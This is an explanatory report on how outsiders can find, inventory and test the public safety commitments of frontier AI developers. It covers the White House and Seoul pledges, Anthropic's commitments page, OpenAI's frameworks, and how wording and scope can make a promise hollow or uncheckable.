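# Public commitment pages: how outsiders can check what AI developers have promised

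## What a commitments page is and why it makes promises checkable

A commitments page is a public web page on which an AI developer gathers the promises it has made about safety and explains how it meets them. Most of these developers are frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 these companies have made dozens of commitments, or public statements that they will or will not do something. Many are voluntary commitments, which no law required the company to make, though some can still have legal effects.

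Few of these promises started out on such a page. Companies made them at summits, in agreements with governments, in blog posts, in their own policies and in interviews. An outsider who wants to know whether a company ever promised to let independent experts test its models has to guess which of those places to search, and then decide which version of the wording counts. Wei, Moulange and colleagues, in *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, spent nine person-hours screening the public statements of only three companies on one subject, AI governance. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, reviewed hundreds of documents to compare 16 companies' conduct with a single set of promises. They complained that companies often remove documents from their websites or bury important ones several layers deep.

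A commitments page shifts this work to the company, which should already know what it has promised. Anthropic opened one in November 2024. It listed 72 promises, according to Swift (2024) in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*.

### The White House and Seoul promises

Two early agreements with governments show where such promises come from and how hard it can be to tell exactly what was promised. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments from seven companies. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined the following summer. In May 2024 the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced another set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul.

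| Agreement | Date | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| White House, first round | 21 July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| White House, second round | 12 September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| White House, third round | 26 July 2024 | Apple |
| Seoul summit, first signatories | 21 May 2024 | From the White House rounds: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI. New: G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, xAI, Zhipu.ai, Technology Innovation Institute |

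The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the original wording of the eight commitments. The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous faults, a practice called red-teaming, and to work toward sharing information about risks with one another and governments. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reward outsiders who report flaws. The remaining commitments were to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, prioritize research on risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Wang and colleagues note that the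 commitments remained in place after President Biden's executive order on AI was withdrawn.

Each Seoul signatory made a more definite promise, to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from a company's models. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which calls for thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable and an account of how the company will stay below them. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below those thresholds. They could change their approach later, but would have to publicly explain what changed and why.

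Nine companies signed both the White House and Seoul commitments. The Seoul signatories reaffirmed nearly everything in the White House commitments, so a company like Google has made roughly the same promises twice in different words. The wording affects which models are covered. Where the July 2023 commitments concern particular models, they cover only those more powerful than anything then on the market. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), changed the test to whether a model was more powerful than the company's own best. The Seoul signatories defined frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A new model that only matched the leading models would therefore fall under the Seoul commitments but not those of July 2023. Whether the September text covered it would depend on the company's other models.

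### Rules, standards and bright lines

A reader who has the right text must still ask whether anyone could tell if the company broke it. The legal distinction between rules and standards helps here. Posner (1997), in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, explains that a legislature enacting a rule specifies in advance which actions will be penalized, while a legislature enacting a standard leaves a court to decide after the event. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a requirement to drive at a "reasonable" speed is a standard. A bright-line rule is clear enough that any observer can tell whether someone has broken it. Coenen (2014), in *Rules Against Rulification*, writes that the US Supreme Court often has to choose between bright-line rules and open-ended standards.

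An AI company's promise to "publish a report every six months" is a rule. If seven months pass without a report, the company's supporters and critics will agree that it has broken its promise. A promise to "act responsibly" is a standard. A critic who thinks a model's release was reckless and an executive who thinks it was prudent can both cite that promise, and neither can show from its wording that the other is wrong.

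Rules and standards also require work at different times. Kaplow (1992) argued in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules typically take more work to create, while standards take more work afterwards, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges what they did. A company that promises to act responsibly leaves its readers to work out what responsibility requires. In law this can be sensible, because a court will eventually work it out, and if cases are rare, that may take less work than having a legislature do it. A voluntary commitment usually has no court to interpret it. Claims Journal (2023) reported that some of the White House commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. So a standard that would work well in a statute may never acquire a settled meaning in a pledge. The case for bright lines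 is therefore stronger for voluntary promises than for legislation.

Rules have a weakness too, because people may follow the letter of a rule in ways that, Posner warns, sometimes defeat the policy behind it. A company that promised a report every six months could keep its word by publishing two pages with no real content. It could close that gap by also promising what each report will contain, since, as Kaplow stresses, how detailed a law is and whether its content is set before or after the conduct are separate matters. But every added detail takes effort to draft, and a precise rule will still catch some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones. In *Problems with Rules*, Sunstein (1995) recommends, among other remedies, giving officials and citizens some legitimate room to revise rules and make them less rigid. The Seoul arrangement applies a version of that idea by letting a company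 alter its approach if it gives its reasons publicly. The Seoul signatories also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which in effect calls for bright lines, although each company was left to draw its own.

### What a single dated list does

The most basic use of a commitments page is to record the exact wording of each promise. Official announcements paraphrase, which can make a promise sound broader than it is. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the White House announced in July 2023 that users would know when content is AI-generated, but the detailed commitment covered sound and images and apparently left out text. Someone who had read only the announcement might wrongly accuse a company of breaking its promise by not labelling an AI-generated essay. The September version added further qualifications,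 including that companies would share information only in ways consistent with privacy law and their contracts. Such disputes are much less likely if a company publishes the exact sentence it regards as its promise and the date it made it.

A commitments page also separates promises from everything else a company says about the future. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' commitments*, a post announcing an outsider's list of such promises, recommends that companies sometimes explain what they plan to do in various situations but keep those explanations distinct from commitments. An executive's remark in an interview could be a plan or a commitment, but it is a commitment once the company puts it on its commitments page.

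A company's own commitments page makes clear who made a promise, which can be hard to tell from a joint document. The July 2023 text refers only to "several companies", so a reader has to match it with a separate announcement to find the signatories' names. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the 16 original Seoul signatories, but an update note on its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations were added on 7 February 2025. Anyone relying on an older copy would wrongly conclude that the later signatories had promised nothing. A current date on a company's page also helps readers tell whether the company still considers itself bound by promises that were meant to lapse. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in effect since January 2026, overlaps with some of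 the 2023 commitments, and the 2023 text alone doesn't show whether a signatory still considers itself bound by them.

A list makes searching faster. Posner describes a similar saving in law, where a person can look up a rule in the code but must study a body of cases to learn what a standard requires. Nine person-hours is more than most reporters, customers or legislative aides will spend to find out what a company once said. Outsiders have built lists for these readers, but such lists last only as long as someone maintains them. Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

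A commitments page also makes gaps easier to see. When promises are scattered, a reader who can't find one doesn't know whether the company never made it or the search missed it. Ee and O'Brien had the full White House text, so they could point out that it contained nothing on how a company decides whether to let the public download a model, and nothing explicit on how red-teaming results affect the decision to release one. A complete list lets readers look for gaps across all of a company's promises. If a Seoul signatory's page has no entry for the Seoul commitments, someone can ask why. Readers can also notice when a promise is removed from a page, which they couldn't do if it existed only in an old press release. In March 2025 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, pointed out that several White House promises had disappeared from Anthropic's page, as People of Color in Tech (2025) reported.

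Finally, everyone who wants to hold the company to its word can use the same text. AI Lab Watch argues that a company that announces a good practice, and demonstrates it where relevant, is more likely to carry it out, can take credit for it, and may lead competitors to follow. Other reporting schemes can also build on the list. For example, Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers a question about how the company classifies risks by referring readers to its commitments page. Employees may gain the most. An engineer who believes that a team skipped a promised test can make a stronger case by quoting a published sentence than by citing a general sense that the company used to care more. A channel for reporting broken commitments, such as the one Anthropic describes, is of little use to staff who cannot find out what the commitments are.

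### What a list leaves open

A commitments page lets readers check what a company promised, but they need other evidence to check whether the company kept the promise. If a company promised a report every six months, a reader can confirm the promise by opening the page, then find the public reports and check their dates. A promise to restrict access to model weights is harder to check because it concerns work inside the company, and an outsider may find no trace of it either way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may well be meeting commitments without publishing any proof, since for most of the White House commitments they never agreed to publish it. An outsider therefore can't conclude that a company broke a promise just because evidence is missing, or that it kept one just because the company says so on its page.

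Putting a vague promise on a commitments page does not make it checkable. President Biden called the 2023 commitments "real" and "concrete" when he announced them, in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Two years later, Wang and colleagues found that the text gave no decidable criteria for whether a company had done enough, and they had to write their own. For example, one of the commitments is to "protecting children". A company can copy those words onto its page, date them and keep them there for years, but readers still won't know what would count as a failure.

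A more hostile view is that public pledges do harm. Wang and colleagues warn that a pledge can create the illusion that a company is taking significant action when it has changed nothing. Posner's account of signals suggests how that could happen. Unreliable merchants adopt a visible gesture that they hope will make them look reliable, and reliable merchants copy it so they aren't mistaken for unreliable ones. Once everyone makes the gesture, it carries no information, but nobody dares to be the first to stop. Signing a White House document takes a company little effort, so when 16 companies do it, the public learns almost nothing about which of them mean it. A commitments page might even make things worse, because a long, orderly list makes a company look diligent.

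The usual argument for listing pledges publicly is that broken ones become easier to expose. People can forget a promise that a company made at a summit and never repeated, but a dated sentence on the company's own website gives journalists something to compare with its conduct. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI made a similar point about the Seoul commitments, telling the UK government that they would help the public judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety. The argument is convincing for promises like publishing a report every six months, provided that somebody checks. It fails for promises like "act responsibly", which create an appearance of accountability but give journalists nothing to expose, so a page made up mainly of such promises deserves suspicion. Exposure may also be a weak penalty, and Ee and O'Brien doubted in 2023 how much force voluntary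 commitments would have without legislation. As one remedy, Wang and colleagues propose that, six months after making a set of commitments, companies publish a report of what they did about each one. The report would still be the company's own account, but outsiders could try to test its claims about conduct.

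## Finding everything a developer has promised

An inventory of a developer's promises is a table with one row per promise, giving its exact words, where they appeared and when. The quickest way to start is to copy the promises the company has already gathered. Searching for the rest takes longer but is necessary, because even Anthropic's commitment page, the fullest that any frontier developer is known to publish, has gaps.

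### How Anthropic's page works

When Anthropic quietly launched its page, Swift counted 72 promises on it, all from the previous 16 months. That period goes back to July 2023, the month of the first White House commitments. Anthropic asked other AI developers for feedback, and its policy chief said the page could be the start of an industry standard. Two years later, no other large developer is known to have built a similar page.

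The page is in the Transparency Hub, a section of Anthropic's website. Anthropic says it arranged the page by theme because the agreements it has signed overlap considerably. The broad themes are risk assessment, security and privacy, public awareness, and effects on society, followed by sections on sexual abuse, elections and terrorist content. Each theme contains entries, such as "Post-Deployment Monitoring", in which Anthropic describes what it does. Most entries have a line headed "Related Commitments", which names the agreements that the work described helps to meet. A list at the bottom of the page summarizes those agreements and links to their full texts.

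In the version with the date 19 November 2024, Anthropic listed eight source documents:

1. the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers
2. the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments
3. the Seoul AI Business Pledge, from the same summit
4. the 2023 White House commitments
5. the Munich accord on AI and elections
6. child-safety principles from Thorn, a non-profit group
7. White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse
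8. the Christchurch Call, on terrorist and extremist content online

The same eight were on the list in August 2025. By July 2026, the "Related Commitments" lines included two more, the Trusted Tech Alliance and the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments.

The tags work well for the New Delhi commitments, a set of voluntary agreements that the Indian government announced at its AI summit in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). According to TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*, the commitments have two parts: tracking how people adopt AI, and improving how well it performs across languages and cultures. Anthropic put the New Delhi tag on two entries, one about its research on AI's economic effects and the other about access to its models, including how it tests them in many languages. A reader who knows the pledge can use the tag to find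 what the company has done about each part.

Other tags are much less precise, because each one applies to a whole entry. The entry on public reporting, for instance, contains seven items, ranging from system cards (the documents a developer publishes with a model, reporting its abilities, tests and risks) to a policy on outside software that connects to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The tag line beneath them names three agreements but doesn't show which of them, if any, calls for a particular item. In a March 2026 copy of the page preserved by Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the tag links to the list at the bottom rather than directly to the agreement, so the reader has to find the right document there.

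The 2023 White House commitments have no tag. They were fourth on the list in both the 2024 and 2025 versions, but no entry in either version names them. Someone checking what Anthropic had done about its White House promise to reward people who report flaws would have to guess that the item on bug bounties was the answer. That guess would be right, but matching every White House promise this way means reading the entire page.

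Another weakness is that the page has only one date, with none for individual entries, and that date can be wrong. The version dated 19 November 2024 describes the Anthropic Economic Index, a research project the company launched in February 2025. Someone evidently edited the text without changing the date. A researcher who trusted it would date Anthropic's plan to update the index regularly months too early.

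### What the other large developers publish

OpenAI has made as many kinds of promise as Anthropic but has scattered them across separate documents. *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, a record in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, covers a post of 26 October 2023 in which the company described its progress on the July 2023 commitments. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, OpenAI published a list of ten safety practices, beginning with testing models before release. It described them as practices it "actively use[s]" rather than as commitments, though several people would reasonably read them as both.

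OpenAI came closest to an accounting in February 2025, just before the Paris summit. Its *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers the commitments from the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Like Anthropic's page, it is arranged by theme, but it has no tags, so readers have to match its paragraphs to individual pledges themselves. It also contains new promises in unlikely places. For example, a paragraph about past system cards ends with a promise to publish one for deep research, a research tool, before expanding access to it. That promise is more precise than most of the pledges OpenAI signed at governments' request, but an inventory of formal pledges alone would miss it.

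OpenAI also now has two frameworks. Its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, is a voluntary safety framework. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework, a compliance framework, meaning one published to satisfy a law. It covers California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company also has a Safety Standards page, where a reader might look for a list of commitments. *Voluntary Government AI Safety Commitments*, a May 2026 record of that page by the commercial monitor ConductAtlas, quotes a general statement that OpenAI "has made voluntary commitments to the US government". The statement mentions research, information sharing and cybersecurity, but ConductAtlas notes that it doesn't specify the commitments' scope, duration or content.

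An inventory of OpenAI's promises has to draw on at least six documents, not counting system cards. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI have each published a safety framework, which is the obvious place to start. None of the five is known to have a page that gathers its other promises.

| Developer | Where to start | Dates | Route back to the original pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One commitments page, plus two frameworks | One date for the whole page | Tags on most entries, links at the bottom |
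| OpenAI | Two frameworks, several posts and a Safety Standards page | Each post and framework has a date | Names some agreements, but doesn't match promises to them |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.0, September 2025 | No known list |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | No known list |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | No known list |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | In print by April 2025 | No known list |
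| xAI | Risk Management Framework | In print by April 2025, revised by that December | No known list |

The dates for Google, Microsoft and Meta come from a March 2026 copy of an outside index, so later versions may exist. All seven companies publish more than system cards. But a safety framework covers severe risks, and many promises concern other things. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all signed the New Delhi commitments, according to TelecomLive. Those commitments include a promise to study how people use AI, and a framework about biological weapons and cyberattacks is the wrong place to look for it.

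Sometimes the only way to learn how a company sees its promises is to ask. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, published an emailed reply in which Amazon said it had continued to invest in safety in line with its voluntary commitments. Amazon cited red-teaming, collaboration with other companies, and work on content provenance (ways of showing where an image or video came from). The reply covers roughly what a commitments page would, but in a few sentences and without links. An email to researchers can help interpret a pledge, but Amazon's customers have no reason to know it exists.

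### Collections kept by outsiders

Several organizations have already done part of the search. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps an index of safety frameworks. By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* linked to frameworks from 12 developers, including smaller ones such as Cohere and Magic, and listed the Seoul signatories that had not published any. The November 2026 version, *Published company policies*, is more useful for historical work because it includes successive editions of Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4. METR notes that indexing a document doesn't mean endorsing it.

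In an April 2025 post, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, named 12 published frameworks from the same 12 developers as METR's list. The match is reassuring, but the Forum cites METR's work in that post and may have consulted its index.

The Frontier Model Forum's membership rules are a less obvious source of promises. Its members in mid-2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Membership*, a member must publicly disclose guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks from frontier models, show that it has safety reviews that may lead it to delay or suspend a model's release, and fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years. Because a company accepts these conditions by joining, they belong in an inventory of promises for any of the six. Anthropic mentions its membership several times on its commitments page but doesn't list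 the conditions among its commitments.

AI Lab Watch covered more kinds of promise than METR does. Its author asked readers to report any missing commitment, whether it concerned extreme risks or was notable for another reason, and said he intended to keep the list current. The list is still a good way to find older promises, but he stopped maintaining the site in 2025, so it can't include any made at the New Delhi summit or later.

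The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, publishes a fourth collection, made up of companies' reports on how they apply the Hiroshima code. Every participant answers the same questions, so in principle a reader can compare companies question by question. Anthropic's report of April 2025 is disappointing because in 36 of its 39 answers, the company refers the reader to its own Transparency Hub, usually to the commitments page. When asked how it tests models or responds to incidents, for instance, it gives only the name of a section.

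Referring readers of the OECD report to its own page saves Anthropic from maintaining two accounts, but it means that the report adds little evidence. That evidence also becomes less useful over time, because the report has a fixed date while the page keeps changing. In April 2025, Anthropic pointed readers to a section called "Security During External Testing", and by August it had renamed that section "Cybersecurity During External Testing". A reader can still work out which section was meant, but it is harder to tell whether the text there is the answer that Anthropic gave the OECD.

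The few fuller answers are worth copying. Anthropic told the OECD that it teaches all new staff about its Responsible Scaling Policy. It also said that, as a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, it has signed an agreement to make it easier to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. In July 2026, the themed entries on Anthropic's own page mentioned neither the training nor the agreement.

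Databases of documents need more caution. AGORA's copy of the Seoul commitments dates from September 2024, before the later signatories joined, and carries a warning that it may be out of date. Summaries can be worse than old copies. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* describes METR's page as probably an analysis of how to assess dangerous abilities, but the saved copy underneath is the index of company policies. The same site's summary of Anthropic's page attributes the commitments to the 2023 White House initiative, which was only one of eight sources even in the earliest version. In both cases the saved text is useful, but the description above it doesn't belong in an inventory.

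### Promises missing from Anthropic's page

A simple way to test whether a company's page is complete is to check whether it includes promises the company is known to have made. Anthropic's page fails this test in several ways, some more excusable than others.

The simplest reason a commitment page can be incomplete is that it is out of date. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a new set of voluntary commitments. A copy of Anthropic's page saved seven weeks later, on 17 November, was still dated 23 July, and the Accord was not among its entries. Anthropic has edited the page before without changing its date, so a careful reader would search the text rather than rely on the date alone. An outsider who treated the page as complete that November would have missed the company's most recent agreement with the US government.

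Timing doesn't explain the omission of older promises. In November 2025 Anthropic promised, in a separate post, to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, even after it retires them. It also promised to interview models before retiring them. Eight months after that post, the July 2026 entries contain nothing about either promise.

Anthropic's page includes a promise to cover increases in consumers' electricity prices caused by its data centres, and to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect them. This promise has no "Related Commitments" line, so as far as a reader can tell, Anthropic made it alone. It is hard to see why the page includes this promise but not the one about retired models. One possible explanation is that the page was meant to cover only agreements with governments and other organizations, which fits the introduction's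 reference to Anthropic's experience with "multiple voluntary frameworks", but that would seem to exclude the electricity promise too.

The page also omits some revisions to the documents it mentions. Anthropic notes that it updated the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, but METR lists three more revisions in April and May, all before the page was dated in July. Someone relying on the page could easily check Anthropic against the February text, which the company had since revised.

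The parts of the page don't always agree. In the August 2025 version, Anthropic described investing in cybersecurity education under the White House's Pledge to America's Youth, but left that pledge out of both the tags and the closing list. The White House commitments of 2023 appeared in the list but had no tag. A reader who checks only the entries or only the list would therefore miss one of them.

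Because of these gaps, a promise's absence from the page is poor evidence that Anthropic never made it, though none of them shows that the company has abandoned a promise. The page is still far more useful than anything Anthropic's competitors are known to offer, and outsiders can test it this closely only because the company put so much in one place.

### Building the inventory

The following order works for any developer, including one with no commitments page. It starts with the sources that contain the most promises, so someone who stops early misses less.

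1. **The company's own list.** Copy every entry and every source document it names. Anthropic links to half-yearly archived copies from its page, and those are worth searching for promises that are no longer on the current one.
2. **Joint pledges.** Read the full text of each agreement and the official list of signatories. Anthropic's list is useful here even for other companies. Someone researching Google can take the agreements Anthropic names and check whether Google signed each one, then add any more recent agreements, such as the Accord.
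3. **Safety frameworks.** METR's index has the voluntary ones and some of the compliance frameworks. Look at both kinds, because a company may promise more in one than in the other.
4. **Posts and system cards.** Concentrate on the weeks around summits and major model releases, and search for phrases such as "we will", "we commit" and "before we release". Leave out statements that the company merely favours a policy. Wei and colleagues found OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic voicing support for proposals such as independent evaluation of models, and supporting a proposal is different from promising to do it.
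5. **Terms and memberships.** Terms of service contain promises to customers, such as Anthropic's undertaking to let them own what its models produce for them. Industry groups have conditions for joining, and companies' OECD reports occasionally contain details that are nowhere else.
6. **Outside assessments and letters.** Use these to find leads, then go back to the company's own words. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which assesses developers one by one, is a recent place to look.

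A useful record of each promise has enough detail for a second person to find the same sentence and understand what it covers. The table shows a possible record for one item on Anthropic's page.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact words | "Risk Reports are published every 3–6 months" |
| Company | Anthropic |
| Location | Commitments page, under "Public Report on AI Systems" |
| Date on the text | 23 July 2026 |
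| Date first promised | Not on the page; check versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Original pledge | Unclear: three agreements share the entry's tag line |
| What it covers | Risks of Anthropic's AI systems |
| Conditions or end date | None on the page |
| Voluntary or binding | Voluntary on this page; check the compliance framework for a similar duty |
| Date of the saved copy | 17 November 2026 |
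| Group | Regular reports on risk |

Conditions should have their own field because a promise can depend on what others do. AI Lab Watch encourages developers to make promises that take effect only if every other frontier developer makes the same promise, in cases where acting alone would burden a developer and achieve little. A company that made such a promise wouldn't break it by waiting for its competitors. End dates matter for similar reasons. The White House commitments, for example, were meant to last only until regulation replaced them.

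The last field, the group, is for duplicates, which are common because companies repeat themselves in slightly different words. The safest rule is to merge promises only when the wording is identical, using one row that lists each location. If the wording differs at all, each version gets its own row, and the rows share a group when they call for the same kind of action.

A developer's statements about the same commitment can seem to conflict, even on a single page. In the version of its page dated November 2024, Anthropic said in one section that it publishes a model card or an addendum with each new model release, and in another that it only publishes a model card with each new model *family* release. The two statements are consistent if an addendum covers every release within a family. But a researcher who had read only the first might accuse the company of breaking its word when a minor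 model appeared without a full card. Someone who had read only the second might not notice that an addendum was due.

Grouping also prevents misleading totals. Swift counted 72 promises in the same material that Anthropic's page lists as eight source documents, and someone who split sentences more finely could count more. A total means little without the rule used to count it, so it is better to report both the number of rows and the number of groups. Comparing one company's rows with another's groups would favor whichever company repeated itself most.

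The rule matters most where a voluntary promise and a legal duty overlap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says it partly overlaps with the Preparedness Framework. If both contain a promise to test for the same danger before release, merging the two promises would save a row but hide that OpenAI wrote one to satisfy California and European law and could drop the other whenever it chose.

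## Telling a testable promise from a description

Many rows in an inventory turn out, on a close reading, to contain no promise at all. Companies put promises next to accounts of what they already do, hopes for the future and news about their programs, sometimes in the same numbered list. Seven questions help to separate them:

1. Who has to act?
2. What do they have to do?
3. What event, if any, triggers the duty?
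4. By when do they have to do it?
5. What evidence would show that they had done it?
6. What exceptions are there?
7. How can the company change the promise?

A promise can be testable without specifying every detail. A promise to publish a report on a schedule, for example, doesn't need a triggering event. Leaving out the deadline or the evidence does the most harm. Without a deadline, outsiders can't show that a company is late, and if the action leaves no public trace, they won't learn whether it happened.

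### Sentences from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic wrote on its July 2026 page that "Risk Reports are published every 3–6 months", which is about as testable as anything on the page. The table compares that sentence with two promises in OpenAI's May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework.

| Question | Anthropic's Risk Reports | OpenAI's changelog | OpenAI's Model Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
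| What | Publish a report on its systems' risks and on whether to continue | Publish changes to the framework, with reasons | Decide whether to update its report on a model's risks |
| Trigger | None | A "material" update | None |
| By when | Six months after the last report | 30 days after the update | Every six months |
| Evidence | A dated report | A dated changelog entry | None, if OpenAI decides against an update |
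| Exceptions | None on the page | Changes that aren't material | Three, including plans for a more capable model within a month |
| Changes | Nothing on the page | OpenAI expects its approach to "evolve" | Same |

Outsiders can check the first of these from publication dates. If six months pass after one Risk Report and no other appears, Anthropic has missed its schedule. The rest of the sentence is harder to check. Anthropic adds that it shares the reports with its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with the power to elect directors, and that the reports are "subject to review by independent external parties". Outsiders can't see whether the board or the trust received a report, and "subject to review" could mean that every report is reviewed or only that it may be. An inventory should list the schedule, the sharing and the external review in separate rows.

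Strictly speaking, even the part about the schedule is a description, because it's in the present tense. Anthropic could answer a complaint by saying that it had only described its practice at the time. That would be a poor answer, since the company introduces the page as an account of how it is "meeting and working towards" its commitments, but writing "we will publish" would have ruled that answer out.

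The changelog promise is also a good one. OpenAI presumably decides which updates are material, but a reader who keeps old copies of the framework can compare them and ask why a large change has no entry. The promise about Model Reports is much weaker than a hurried reader might think, because OpenAI promises only to decide every six months whether a new report is necessary, not to publish one. Outsiders can't see that decision or the release plans that might excuse it. OpenAI also promises to assess the whole framework at least once every 12 months, so the first assessment for SB 53 is due by January 2027. But it doesn't promise to publish the assessment, so the deadline is of little use to outsiders.

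A statement that a developer "may" do something is not a promise to do it. Anthropic's entry on risk assessment lists nine items, and the eighth reads "Before releasing new models, we conduct thorough testing to identify potential risks". By itself, that has an actor, an action and a deadline. But the list opens with "we may employ the following techniques", so testing before release is only something Anthropic might do. Releasing a model without any testing would not break a promise in this list, though it might break one in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A list of measures against child sexual abuse material has the same opening. Anthropic may well do everything on both lists, and "may" is probably there because not every technique suits every model. Reading the words above a list before quoting an item from it helps avoid mistaking an option for a promise.

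Some statements are easy to test but aren't promises. For example, Anthropic notes that the system prompt on Claude.ai, the standing instructions its model receives, includes the date at which the model's knowledge ends. Anthropic publishes updates to its system prompts, so a reader can check this in a few minutes. If Anthropic removed the date, the description would be outdated, but Anthropic wouldn't have broken a promise.

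### How scope can empty a promise

A promise with a clear action and good evidence can still apply to almost nothing because of a definition elsewhere in the document. For example, the two versions of the 2023 White House commitments set different bars for promises about particular models. The July text covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The September text set the bar at the company's own best model.

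Suppose each AI model has a score for overall power. A company called Leader has the strongest model on the market, which scores 100. The best model from its rival, Follower, scores 60.

| Hypothetical release | July text | September text |
|---|---|---|
| Leader releases a model that scores 110 | Covered | Covered |
| Leader releases a cheaper model that scores 90 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Follower releases a model that scores 80 | Not covered | Covered |
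| Follower releases a model that scores 100 | Not covered | Covered |
| A newcomer's first model scores 95 | Not covered | Unclear, since it has no earlier model to beat |
| Leader keeps a 120 in-house and releases a 110 | Covered | Not covered |

The September text works far better for companies whose models trail the leaders'. If Cohere or Stability AI had signed the July wording, either could have released a new model less capable than GPT-4 without having to red-team it or publish a report on it, so the July promises would have required almost nothing of such companies.

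The last row comes from a small difference in wording. In July the comparison was with models that companies had released, while in September it was with the most advanced model the company had "produced". Read literally, the September text contains a loophole that probably nobody intended. A company could hold back its strongest model and release a slightly weaker one that beats everything on the market, and the commitment would not apply to that release.

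The word "current" causes more trouble, because it could mean July 2023 or the day of a release. Suppose that a year later the best model on the market scores 150, and Follower, whose own best scores 120, releases a model that scores 130. Under the first meaning, the bar is still 100 and the July text covers the release. Under the second, the bar is 150 and the text doesn't cover it, so only a company whose new model beats every other on the market would have to test it. Early readers didn't have to choose between the two meanings, because both gave the same result in July 2023. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's analysis, took the commitments to apply only to the next generation of models, which was correct at the time under either meaning.

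There was a reason to limit the commitments to models beyond the frontier, which CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, called an important category to regulate. But CNAS warned that this left out every system no more capable than GPT-4, and apparently narrower systems too. A specialized biology model, for instance, could be dangerous without being "overall" more powerful than a chatbot. It is also unclear whether the July signatories, such as Google, took on the wider scope, because the September text doesn't mention the earlier one.

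A commitment can also contain limits on scope that are easy to miss. In both versions, the companies agree to develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated sound and images, and to use them on systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed". Neither version sets a date for developing it. Under this wording, a company still working on its watermark years later could keep releasing image generators without marking the pictures they produce.

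### Common weak forms

Much of what companies publish as commitments describes past practice. In its February 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that it "regularly publishes system cards" and listed six it had released since signing the White House commitments. The list is useful evidence of what OpenAI did, but it doesn't commit the company to publishing a card for its next model. A critic who found a model without a card could fairly call it a change of habit, but that sentence alone wouldn't justify calling it a broken promise.

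Aims are harder to spot because they often contain the word "commit". The White House signatories "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, and promise to "work toward" sharing information. Anthropic says it will continue to invest in making its products work across languages. Such promises have no end point, and almost any step counts as keeping them. Wang and colleagues raise the same problem with the White House text on red-teaming, which leaves open how much the companies should do.

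Other promises depend on a condition that only the company can judge. The usual sign is a phrase like "as appropriate". For example, Anthropic shows an elections banner "when appropriate in select countries". A more serious example is the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model if nothing can keep its risks below the company's thresholds. In AGORA's copy of the text, the companies assess whether the remaining risk is low enough, so the promise takes effect only if a company concludes that its own model's risk is intolerable.

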